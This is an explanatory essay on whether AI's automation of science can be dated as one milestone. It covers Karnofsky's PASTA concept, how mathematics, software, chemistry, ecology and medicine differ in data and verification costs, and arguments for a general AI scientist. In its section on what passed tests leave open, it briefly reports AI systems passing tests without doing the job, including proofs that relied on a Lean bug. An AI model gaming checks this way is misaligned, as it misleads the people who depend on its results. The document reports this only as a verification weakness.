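# Can one milestone mark the automation of science? Differences between scientific fields and what they mean for AI timelines

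## What it would mean for AI to automate science

Automating science means having machines do the work that scientists now do: choosing a question, reading what others have found, designing and running experiments, analysing the data and judging whether the answer is right. Computers took over parts of this work, such as long calculations, decades ago. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have in mind a point at which AI systems do all or nearly all of the work and research no longer depends on human researchers. Many of them treat that point as a single event and try to predict the year it will happen. These forecasts, called "AI timelines", influence decisions about how soon laboratories and governments must be ready for very capable AI.

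The automation of science may not be a single event that can be forecast, because AI could take over different kinds of scientific work at very different times. A mathematician can finish a proof at a desk, but an ecologist who wants to know how a forest recovers from fire may have to watch it for decades. A clinical researcher needs patients, their consent and enough time for a treatment to work or fail.

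Forecasters single out science because so much else depends on it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the argument in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). New ideas come from human minds, whose number grows slowly, but an AI that could do research could be run as many copies, some of them temporary and some at higher speed. If some of those copies found cheaper ways to build and run AI, there would be more copies to look for the next improvement, and the cycle would repeat. Karnofsky argues that present-day computers do not start this cycle because people still have to carry out some of the steps, so the supply of people limits the pace.

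The argument assumes that research is short of minds, but research also needs instruments, materials, energy and waiting time, and more minds do not automatically bring more of these. Machines have far outdone people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet the world economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year on average in the 1960s and by only about 3 per cent in the 2010s. This is weak evidence against Karnofsky, since economic growth is a rough proxy for the pace of science and he expects the explosion only once people are no longer part of the process. But it is a reason to doubt that each further piece of automation will speed up progress in proportion.

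### Karnofsky's definition

Karnofsky wanted to forecast what he called PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. The term refers to an AI system, or a collection of systems working together, that "can essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" advances in science and technology. PASTA was his main example of "transformative AI", which is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He also hoped to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people in all areas, because he thought something narrower would be enough to change the world.

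Karnofsky sketched two ways PASTA might come about. Developers might train separate AIs for separate roles, with some writing papers, some criticising designs, some checking for errors or originality, and "manager" AIs dividing up the work. Or an AI might first acquire general abilities, such as learning from a textbook, and then learn a science much as a student does. He pictured PASTA emerging from many commercial systems, each with its own customers, rather than from one deliberate project. The systems' combined abilities would grow until some set of them could do everything that used to require a human. PASTA would then arrive as soon as AI gained the last missing ability, even if that ability were a mundane one.

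Two words in the definition limit what AI would have to automate. "Needed" means that humans could still do research that isn't required to speed up science and technology, so one could argue that PASTA does not require an AI palaeontologist. "Essentially" allows an unspecified amount of the needed work to remain unautomated too. But PASTA is broader than science in that it also covers technology, including the design of manufacturing processes.

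### Capability, use and speed

"AI automates science" may be a claim about what AI can do, what people use it to do, or how it affects the pace of discovery. Forecasters often fail to distinguish these claims.

On the capability reading, science is automated when AI can do what scientists do, whether or not anyone lets it. This is closest to Karnofsky's wording, since he writes of systems that "can" automate. On the use reading, AI must actually be doing the work. A hospital may insist on a human investigator long after an AI could run the trial, and a university may lack the money or the desire to replace its staff. On the speed reading, AI must make science go much faster, which is the reason for caring about the date.

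Any of these can happen without the others. AI might analyse every telescope image while astronomers still wait for observing time, in which case AI would be widely used but astronomy would speed up only a little. Science might also speed up a great deal while people still do a small part of the work that is hard to automate, and the capability reading would then give a later date than the speed reading.

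The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* illustrates the gap between capability and impact with a hypothetical example. If the AI of 2025 could set off a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but the AI of 2026 actually did so, it is unclear which of the two should be called "transformative". The post also notes that a definition by impact depends on the world as well as on the AI, so the same system could qualify in one economy but not in another. For science, the relevant conditions would include laboratory space, regulation and funding.

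### An argument over vagueness

Karnofsky (2021), in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that something enough like PASTA would exist by 2036, about a 50 per cent chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He could not point to any measured quantity whose trend leads up to this. He also noted that AI progress has an odd order, since programs played superhuman chess long before any could reliably tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog.

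A reader objected in the comments under the post that it was unclear what the percentages were percentages of. The reader was applying a standard from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, that questions should be precise enough for people to agree later on the answer. "Transformative" seemed to fall well short of that standard. The world economy nearly tripled during the 80 years of the Industrial Revolution, from 1760 to 1840, but grew roughly thirtyfold in the 80 years to 2020. Someone could therefore argue that ordinary software has already helped bring about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

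The reader saw a different gap in the definition of PASTA. It doesn't specify how much science must speed up, so a slight speed-up and a thousandfold one would both fit, and it includes no test for whether PASTA has been reached. Full automation also doesn't have to be sudden. Scientists of an earlier century might say that machines already do most of what they would have called science, and going from 90 to 99 per cent automation could take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate.

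Karnofsky agreed with much of this. He accepted that "transformative AI" was vague and unsuitable for giving to superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. He still thought the term referred to something important, and he knew of no better way to refer to it. On PASTA, he held that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than ever, but granted that this was not self-evident and that his series had not tightly proven it. The reader then asked why a concept unsuitable for forecasts that anyone can check would be suitable for forecasting a year.

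Suppose a project needs 300 days of human work and nothing else. If AI does 90 per cent of it instantly, 30 days remain and the project goes ten times faster. At 99 per cent, three days remain and it goes a hundred times faster. So Karnofsky can be right that a very high degree of automation brings a huge speed-up, and the reader can be right that the world might take years to get there. This example leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which is where the sciences differ most. On the narrower point, the reader seems to be right, because the speed-up is a prediction about PASTA and the definition does not specify how large it must be.

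A sharper definition has its own drawback, though. A forecaster could predict the year in which AI can replace 99 per cent of today's fully remote jobs, which is easier to check. But anyone who wants to know how long the world has to prepare would then need a second forecast, of how that year relates to the change they are worried about. Karnofsky worked backwards from the outcome that mattered to him, which made his definition less precise.

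Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found the vagueness in the forecast itself. ("Red-teaming" means criticizing something to find its weak points.) They examined three of the studies behind Karnofsky's numbers, each of which gives probabilities for a different event. The three are a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, a report by Ajeya Cotra that starts from comparisons with biological brains, and a report by Tom Davidson that relies mostly on general base rates.

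| Forecast | Event | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 25% | 69% |
| Cotra | AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable | 18% | 80% |
| Davidson | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% | 18% |
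| Karnofsky | Transformative AI, with PASTA as the main case | more than 10% | about 67% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in method, so the table does not show how much the choice of event matters. But the events differ in ways that are relevant to science. Grace's covers every task, including physical ones such as a chemist's bench work. Davidson's is mainly about cognitive tasks. Cotra's is an economic effect that AI would have if it were fully used, and it need not track research.

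Karnofsky did not regard this as a major issue. He answered that all of these events require something at least as capable as PASTA, so the studies should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA by a given year. Grilo and Holm mostly accepted the direction of the argument and judged his overall numbers reasonable. But they asked for a clearer definition and for a justification for calling the issue minor, since PASTA might come much earlier than the other events. Cotra's event looks like the weakest fit, because AI that took over ordinary office and factory work might raise growth that much while humans still did parts of science.

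### Fields, tasks and checking

To ask whether science is one thing to automate, it helps to have a few terms for how its parts differ.

In formal fields, such as mathematics and much of computer science, proof or computation alone can settle a result. In empirical fields, such as chemistry and medicine, settling a result requires evidence from the world. Some empirical fields, such as astronomy and palaeontology, are observational, meaning that researchers mostly cannot intervene on what they study. For example, nobody can rerun the formation of a galaxy or the extinction of the dinosaurs.

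Verification is finding out whether a proposed result is right, by checking a proof, running a test, doing an experiment or making an observation. Some writers call the experimental kind "validation". Computer programs can do much of the verification in mathematics, but no similar program can check the claim that a drug prevents strokes. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, although a person may still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem.

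How quickly a field can check its results affects how AI might learn to do research, as well as how people would check its work. As an admittedly impractical illustration, Karnofsky imagined training an AI on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which human judges rate how quickly its moves advance science. In mathematics the judges could use a proof assistant, but in ecology they might have to rate a proposal years before anyone knew whether it was correct.

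A research task is one kind of work within research, such as reading the literature, designing an experiment, running it or analysing the data. Machines usually take over part of a job before the whole, so people may say "AI has automated chemistry" when software plans the synthesis but a person still repairs the equipment. Different fields also share some tasks. For example, biologists and economists both analyse data.

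### Which date is the date?

Suppose AI can do everything a mathematician does by 2028, everything a chemist does by 2034 and everything an ecologist does by 2050 (the dates are invented). One forecaster might say that AI automates science in 2034 and another might say 2050, even though they agree about every field. They would seem to disagree about AI, but only because they chose different aggregate milestones, meaning single events or dates that mark the automation of science as a whole.

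Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, describes a similar problem with AGI. People who use the term disagree about whether AI must match humans or exceed them, and whether it must do so at all tasks or only at cognitive ones. It once seemed possible that these disagreements would hardly matter in practice. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, or from preschool to a doctorate, it would have met the various definitions at nearly the same time. Similarly, the choice among sensible rules for the science milestone matters little if all fields are automated within a year or two of one another, but if they are automated decades apart, that choice may change the forecast more than any evidence about AI does.

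There is also a case for studying the order of events instead of looking for a single date. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI will transform the world in many ways, such as through economic growth and robotic manufacturing. It asks which will come first, since the early changes may remake the world before the hardest problems arrive. Applied to research, that would mean asking which sciences AI automates first and how that affects the rest.

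Four positions on the question have taken shape:

- One general ability will automate every science, so the dates for the separate fields will fall close together and a single milestone makes sense.
- The phrase "automating science" has no single meaning, because the fields differ too much in their data, experiments and methods of checking for one date to describe them all.
- Forecasters should count research tasks instead of disciplines, and track how much of the reading, designing, experimenting and analysing AI can do wherever it occurs.
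- A few fields are enough, because automating the right ones, AI research in particular, would transform the world or speed up the remaining sciences whether or not AI had yet mastered them.

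## How the fields differ in data, experiment cost and checking

How soon AI can take over research in a field depends partly on how easily it can test whether an idea is right. Mathematics, software, chemistry and materials, ecology, and clinical medicine cover most of the range from easy to hard testing. They differ in how much of their data a computer can use, how much another test costs, and how reliably a test shows whether an idea is right.

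### What there is to learn from

Language models can read most of the mathematics written down over the centuries. A smaller part exists in Lean, and AI is adding to it quickly. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 AI agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean within a week. Coverage is still patchy, though. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to translate 20 research papers on optimization, but first had to translate part of a textbook because Lean's main library lacked much of the background theory.

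In mathematics, developers can also generate new training data by letting an AI attempt proofs, having a program check them and rewarding the AI for those that pass. An AI trained this way is not limited to what people have written, as The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* points out. Software also has plenty of data, because there are huge public archives of code and anyone can run a program to get new data on what it does.

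Chemists have large datasets too, but many of the numbers come from calculations rather than experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists OMol25 among the big releases of 2025. The dataset holds more than 100 million results from density functional theory, an approximate way of computing the properties of molecules from quantum mechanics. A model trained on those results learns to imitate the approximation, including its errors.

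Ecology probably has the least data of the five fields. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Google DeepMind, describes a chronic lack of data on most of the natural world, including the soil and the deep ocean. Satellites can photograph a whole forest, but they don't record which insects and fungi live under the trees.

Medicine has plenty of data, but most of it is poorly suited to showing whether a treatment works. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records will link the drug to early death even if it helps. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that records of the past establish correlations, not causes. Such records can't reliably predict what will happen under new conditions unless researchers add assumptions that may be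 wrong.

So far, data seem to have mattered more than theory. Stanford HAI finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs have mostly come in fields with good data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

### What one more test costs

Lean can check a finished proof using only computer time. The expense is in writing the proof in Lean. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formally proved at least 91 per cent of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, at about $5 per problem. Research-level work costs more. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library of results in economics and computation, used AI processing that would have cost about $16,400 at June 2026 list prices. That excludes the "expensive" part of the work, in which a person who can read Lean compares the formal statements with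 the original papers.

*Beyond the Library* reports that the 500-page textbook cost over $100,000 and calls the price prohibitive. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the cost was at or below the salaries of human experts doing the same job.

Software developers pay only for computer time when they run a test suite, the set of automatic checks that comes with a program. The price varies widely, since the tests for a small program may finish in seconds and those for a large one may occupy many machines for hours. But some questions about software are expensive to answer. For example, finding out whether a new training method improves a large AI model may require training one.

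In chemistry and neighbouring fields, a test usually needs a physical sample. Griffin and colleagues say that determining one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, depending on the protein. For a similar sum, Gloeckle and colleagues produced about 5,900 formal definitions and results from a textbook, at roughly $17 each. These figures give some idea of how much a research budget buys in each field, although the textbook's theorems were already known and a new protein structure is a discovery.

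Protein structures can be predicted much faster than they can be tested. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting them, has filled a free database with 200 million predictions. Determining that many structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would cost $20 trillion. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that the rate of experimental structure determination has hardly changed.

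Materials scientists are in a similar position. Computers can now propose millions of new crystal structures, but somebody still has to make each candidate and measure the result. The cost depends on the ingredients, the equipment and how many attempts fail, and it varies too much between materials for a single figure to be useful. Some ingredients are naturally scarce, and a few countries control most of the supply of the rare earth elements used in strong magnets.

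A season of ecological fieldwork has no standard cost either. A student counting plants near a university may need little more than wages and a bus fare, whereas an expedition to sample the deep ocean needs a ship. Fieldwork is also unusual in depending on conditions that money can't control, such as the weather. An ecologist studying drought can pay for more plots this summer, but still has to wait for a dry year if it rains.

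Clinical medicine is the most expensive of the five fields. The best-known estimate, by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues in 2016, is that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public records to estimate a median of about $1 billion. Both figures include spending on drugs that failed and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. They cover a whole programme of research, and a single trial costs far less. The ratio between $2.6 billion and the $5 competition problem therefore doesn't measure how much harder medicine is to automate.

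### Eroom's law and the price of a genome

Drug development has been getting more expensive for decades. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues described a trend in which the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubles roughly every nine years. They called it Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips have improved while drug development has become more expensive. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years.

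The trend continued despite large improvements in the tools for finding drugs, including computer-aided design and machines that screen many compounds at once. Tomašev and colleagues attribute much of the cost to clinical trials, which require recruiting patients, monitoring them and administering the study. Earlier successes also make later ones harder. A new blood-pressure drug, for example, has to compete with the good ones already on sale, and a small improvement over a good drug is harder to detect than a large improvement over no treatment.

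This is a reason to doubt that AI will speed up medicine by proposing better molecules, because chemists' methods for proposing them kept improving throughout the period. It does not prove that AI will fail in the same way. If AI could predict which candidates would fail in patients, companies would waste less money on those failures, which account for a large part of total spending.

Costs can also fall sharply. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and well under $1,000 by 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. A forecaster in 2001 who assumed that genetic data would stay expensive would have been badly wrong. Sequencing may have become so much cheaper because a machine does the measuring and engineers could redesign it many times, while a clinical trial spends much of its budget on people. If so, the next steep price drop is most likely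 to come in tests that machines could do almost entirely, such as making and measuring materials.

AI could make clinical trials cheaper or more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to help find suitable patients and keep them enrolled. But they also expect it to produce treatments tailored to ever smaller groups, and it will be hard to find enough volunteers to test a treatment that suits one patient in 10,000.

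### What a passed test leaves open

A cheap test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the kinds of check available to AI researchers, with formal proof checkers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and the opinions of AI models near the bottom. Each kind can fail differently.

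A proof can pass Lean's checks even though the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five widely used collections of Lean problems. In one exercise, the translator kept an inequality but left out the question of when its two sides are equal. Other errors came from Lean's conventions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that relies on ordinary subtraction can change meaning without anyone noticing. One problem had contradictory assumptions, which made it trivial to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction.

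Their automatic checkers confirmed 398 defects in about 10,000 problems. These figures don't give a reliable error rate, because many of the problems are copies of one another and the checkers could not detect every kind of mistake. The results from Bai and colleagues are easier to interpret. All 20 of their translated papers passed Lean's checks, but when experts compared the 494 formal items with the originals, 21 did not match. In one kind of failure, the translation assumed key facts that the proof should have derived.

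AI does not yet catch all of these errors itself. Bai and colleagues' system already included an agent to compare each statement with its source. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to prove them and restructuring the proofs until a person found counterexamples.

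Still, this weakness is small by the standards of other fields. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so only a small part needs human judgement. Bai and colleagues also corrected all 21 errors and ran the proofs through Lean again.

Software tests leave a bigger gap, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program that sorts a hundred sample lists correctly may crash when it gets an empty one. An AI rewarded for passing tests may also find a way to pass them without doing the job. Even proof checkers, which are also software, have had this problem. Before version 4.20, Lean had a bug that let one command report success without a properly checked theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

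Unlike proofs and test suites, experiments test claims against the physical world, but their results are noisy and need interpretation. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists then questioned whether it had correctly identified what was in its samples. Novelty can be equally hard to establish. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a published correction to a widely cited result in automated materials discovery. The "novel" compounds were new to the prediction software but not necessarily to science, and one had leaked in from the training data.

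Repeating a measurement reduces random noise but doesn't correct a biased instrument or interpretation. Ecologists also have to deal with differences in soil, weather and neighbouring species, so even an experiment that assigns treatments to plots at random may give a different result at another site.

Statistics helps to separate real effects from luck, but AI could overwhelm the usual safeguards. If AI agents test 1,000 false ideas on the same data at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will look true by chance. The Transmitter suggests keeping some data private, so that researchers can explore one part and confirm their findings on the other. This is easy enough in a field with large shared datasets, but an ecologist with only 20 plots can't spare ten of them for confirmation.

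Clinical trials guard best against misleading correlations because researchers assign patients to treatments at random. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment. But the result applies most directly to the kind of people who enrolled. A drug that works in middle-aged patients with one disease may work less well in 80-year-olds with four. Researchers also struggle to recruit from some communities, so doctors have little evidence about how well treatments work for those patients.

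Simulation lets researchers in the empirical fields test ideas for roughly what a software test costs. They already use it to study how drugs bind to proteins and how the climate may change. But a simulation is only as good as its model of the world, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit the model's errors. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which ideas are worth a real experiment. Griffin and colleagues, who are generally more optimistic about AI in science, also expect simulations to guide physical experiments more often than replace them.

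These differences matter more as ideas become easier to generate. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI has made plausible papers much easier to produce but has not made them easier to check by as much. In mathematics the extra output can go straight to a proof checker, while in medicine and ecology most of it has to wait to be checked.

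### What AI has changed so far

If cheap and decisive tests were all that mattered, AI should have helped least in medicine. The evidence from published papers doesn't show that.

Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a study for the European Commission, examined about 3 million papers in 80 fields from 2000 to 2022. They compared papers that involved AI with papers that did not, using citations and signs of novelty, such as words and phrases that had not appeared in earlier papers. The AI papers did better in most fields, little or no better in some and worse in a few. They did better on both measures in several medical fields, including cancer imaging and the study of drug targets. In human genetics, they gained in citations but not much in novelty. The fields with the weakest results included project estimation and production rates, which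 belong to management and engineering.

Across all fields, AI papers received about 3 per cent more citations. Their odds of being in the most-cited 1 per cent were about 40 per cent higher.

Bianchini and colleagues suspected that AI helps most where knowledge is fragmented and researchers have to connect ideas from distant areas. Cancer imaging, for example, draws on physics, biology and data analysis. Their results supported the hypothesis for new words and phrases but were inconclusive for citations.

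The study is weaker evidence about automation than it might seem. A paper on cancer imaging can be original and well cited before any patient has benefited, so these measures barely reflect the expensive tests. The novelty score may also make AI-assisted work look more original than it is. The new terms the researchers found include DeepDTA and ClassyFire, which are names of software tools, and people who build tools tend to name them. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that better teams may have been quicker to adopt AI. The data stop in 2022, before most scientists had used a large language model.

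Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They then mapped the papers, placing similar ones close together, and measured how much of the map a sample covered. AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than other papers, and the narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of their subfields.

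Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for why AI use concentrates on some topics, and found that topics with abundant data attracted a disproportionate share of the AI work. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to its share. The researchers worry that this concentration draws scientists away from questions where data are scarce by nature, such as how natural phenomena originated.

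The two studies are compatible. A single AI paper can combine ideas in a new way while AI papers as a group crowd into the same well-documented areas, and a field such as cancer imaging can have plenty of images and still draw on scattered knowledge. Neither study can show that AI caused the differences. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science because those fields develop AI methods, so their results can't show how these two fields compare with the others.

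A 4.63 per cent narrowing is modest, and most of the AI in these papers was used to analyse data, not to replace scientists. But if more capable systems follow the same pattern, they will automate the well-documented parts of each field first. Some gaps in automation would then appear within a single field, for example between ecology that can be observed by satellite and soil ecology.

### The five fields side by side

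The prices in the table cover different amounts of work, from a single competition problem to a whole drug programme, so only the large differences between them are very informative.

| Field | Data a computer can use | Cost of one more test | What a passed test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Centuries of text, growing formal libraries, and new proofs that AI can generate and check | About $5 for a competition problem; over $100,000 for a whole textbook (both 2026) | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
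| Software | Large public archives of code, plus whatever running it produces | Computer time, from seconds on one machine to the training of a large AI model | Every case that nobody tested |
| Chemistry and materials | Very large sets of calculated results, with measurements harder to come by | About $100,000 for one protein structure (2024); for a new material, it depends on ingredients, equipment and failed attempts | What the sample really is, and whether it is new |
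| Ecology | Satellite images and patchy field records, with little on the soil or deep ocean | Wages, travel and equipment for a season, from a local survey to a research ship | Whether the result holds at another site or in another year |
| Clinical medicine | Many patient records, which show correlations more readily than causes | About $2.6 billion (2016 estimate) or $1 billion (2020 estimate) per approved drug, including failures | Whether the treatment works in people unlike those in the trial |

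## The view that one general ability can automate every science

Mathematicians, ecologists and doctors may think in much the same way, even though they test ideas very differently. A chemist and an ecologist both notice something unexplained, come up with possible explanations, work out what each one predicts and look for evidence that distinguishes between them. If research consists of these steps, an AI that learned to do them well could do research in any field once it had read the literature, and it would make sense to give a single date for the automation of science.

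### Unity of laws and unity of method

The idea that science is a single enterprise is much older than AI. In 1934 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote that one language could express every empirical claim, that all facts are of one kind, and that people come to know them by the same method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these three claims as a single thesis, but one could be true without the others.

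In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam (1958) distinguished several kinds of unity. Unity of language would mean that scientists could replace the terms of every science with those of one, such as physics. Unity of laws, which is stronger, would mean that the laws of one science could explain everything that the laws of the others explain. Unity of method, which they mentioned but set aside, would mean that all the empirical sciences use the same standards of explanation and evidence.

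Oppenheim and Putnam sorted the objects of science into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. The objects at each level consist of objects from the level below, so a theory about the parts might explain whatever a theory about the whole explains. If scientists found such a theory at every level, the chain of explanations would run from social groups down to particles. Oppenheim and Putnam recommended the idea that this can be done as a working hypothesis, which scientists could reasonably accept for now and work on, knowing that it might fail. They did not claim that anyone had already done it.

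The unity of laws is neither sufficient nor necessary for a general AI scientist. Even if the hypothesis is true, an AI that knew all of physics would still have to study people to learn psychology, because deriving one person's behaviour from particles would be "hopelessly impractical", as Oppenheim and Putnam themselves say. And even if ecology never reduces to physics, one AI could automate both if the same way of investigating works in both. The unity of laws can help indirectly, because scientists who know the laws of the parts can sometimes calculate an answer instead of running an experiment, as chemists do with quantum mechanics.

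Only the unity of method bears directly on automation, and some philosophers deny that the sciences share a method. Even if they do, one general ability may not be enough to automate them all, because two fields can agree on what counts as evidence but need different skills to get it. For example, a crop scientist and a cell biologist may both insist on a controlled comparison, but the crop scientist has to persuade farmers to plant different crops, while the cell biologist has to keep cells alive in a dish.

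### Discovery as a search

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of AI, held that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving, of the kind people use on puzzles. The solver searches a set of possibilities. There are usually too many to try them all, so the solver relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing where to look next. If Simon was right, discovery doesn't require a special kind of genius, and a programmer could write down heuristics that work in several sciences.

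Simon tried this with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow in a series of programs called BACON. Ross King explains in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that BACON rediscovered known laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Two of its rules are enough to find a famous law of astronomy. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. In the table, D is a planet's average distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's, and P is its orbital period in years.

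| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, and this is Kepler's third law. The two rules are not specific to planets. The pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, so under the second rule the program multiplies them and finds Boyle's law, which holds that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature.

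BACON is good evidence that a few general rules can find a law when given the right data, but people had already decided what to measure. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins objects that BACON's data already fitted Kepler's laws, and that the program did not collect the data or separate them from noise.

DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1960s and 1970s, also suggests that general rules are not enough. It matched experts at working out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It combined search with a large store of chemical knowledge, and King concludes that intelligence depends on such specialist knowledge as well as on general reasoning. This is now less of a problem for the view, because language models learn from the literature of every field, so nobody has to enter the knowledge by hand.

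King's "robot scientists" went beyond BACON by collecting their own data. Adam, which he and his colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, studied what genes do in yeast. It stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to revise each hypothesis's probability. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery and used each round's results to choose what to test next.

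Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose there are 16 hypotheses and exactly one is true. Testing them one at a time could take 15 experiments, but four are enough if each rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. So better reasoning can speed up laboratory work as well as theory. Still, the robot scientist Adam could run its experiments only because people had built it a laboratory for yeast. Many other fields could use the same cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision, but they would need different equipment.

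King thinks that today's large AI models make it possible to build systems far more general than Adam or Eve. In his view, AI can already do the separate parts of science, and the remaining problem is to integrate them. He also argues that science suits AI better than business or war, because in science there is no opponent trying to deceive it. But he says people are still better at the unwritten know-how of experiments, and at telling important questions from those that are merely easy to answer.

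### What today's advocates expect

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on science, makes a case close to Simon's in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). He argues that many of the hardest scientific problems are at their core problems of search and reasoning, and that AI is "domain agnostic", meaning it can take in information from any field. Almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, but an AI could draw on both and notice connections that specialists miss. If so, a general AI would do some research that no individual scientist can do now.

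Kohli's main examples, however, are specialised systems. AlphaFold learned from protein structures, and GNoME, which predicts stable crystals, learned from data on materials. Neither can do the other's task. Kohli says protein folding suited AI because it offered a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data. These examples support the claim that similar learning methods work in several well-documented fields. That is a weaker claim than that one system could work in all fields. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials and rated 380,000 of them as stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of scientific progress, but that figure depends on counting predictions as progress.

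*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most careful account of what a general ability could and could not speed up. Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory equipment or tell people what to do. According to *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by the blogger cpwalker, Amodei said in February 2026 that he was 90 per cent confident of having such AI within ten years.

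Amodei doesn't expect this AI to solve everything at once. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He lists five things that could limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
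- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people.** These include the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** For example, there is a limit to how many transistors can fit on a chip.

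He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system that CRISPR comes from, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei takes delays like this as a sign that talented researchers were scarce, and thinks that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He therefore estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

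The CRISPR example is suggestive, but hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was. Bacteria have many odd features that never led to a useful tool, and in the 1980s it would have taken a lot of laboratory work to find out which features would.

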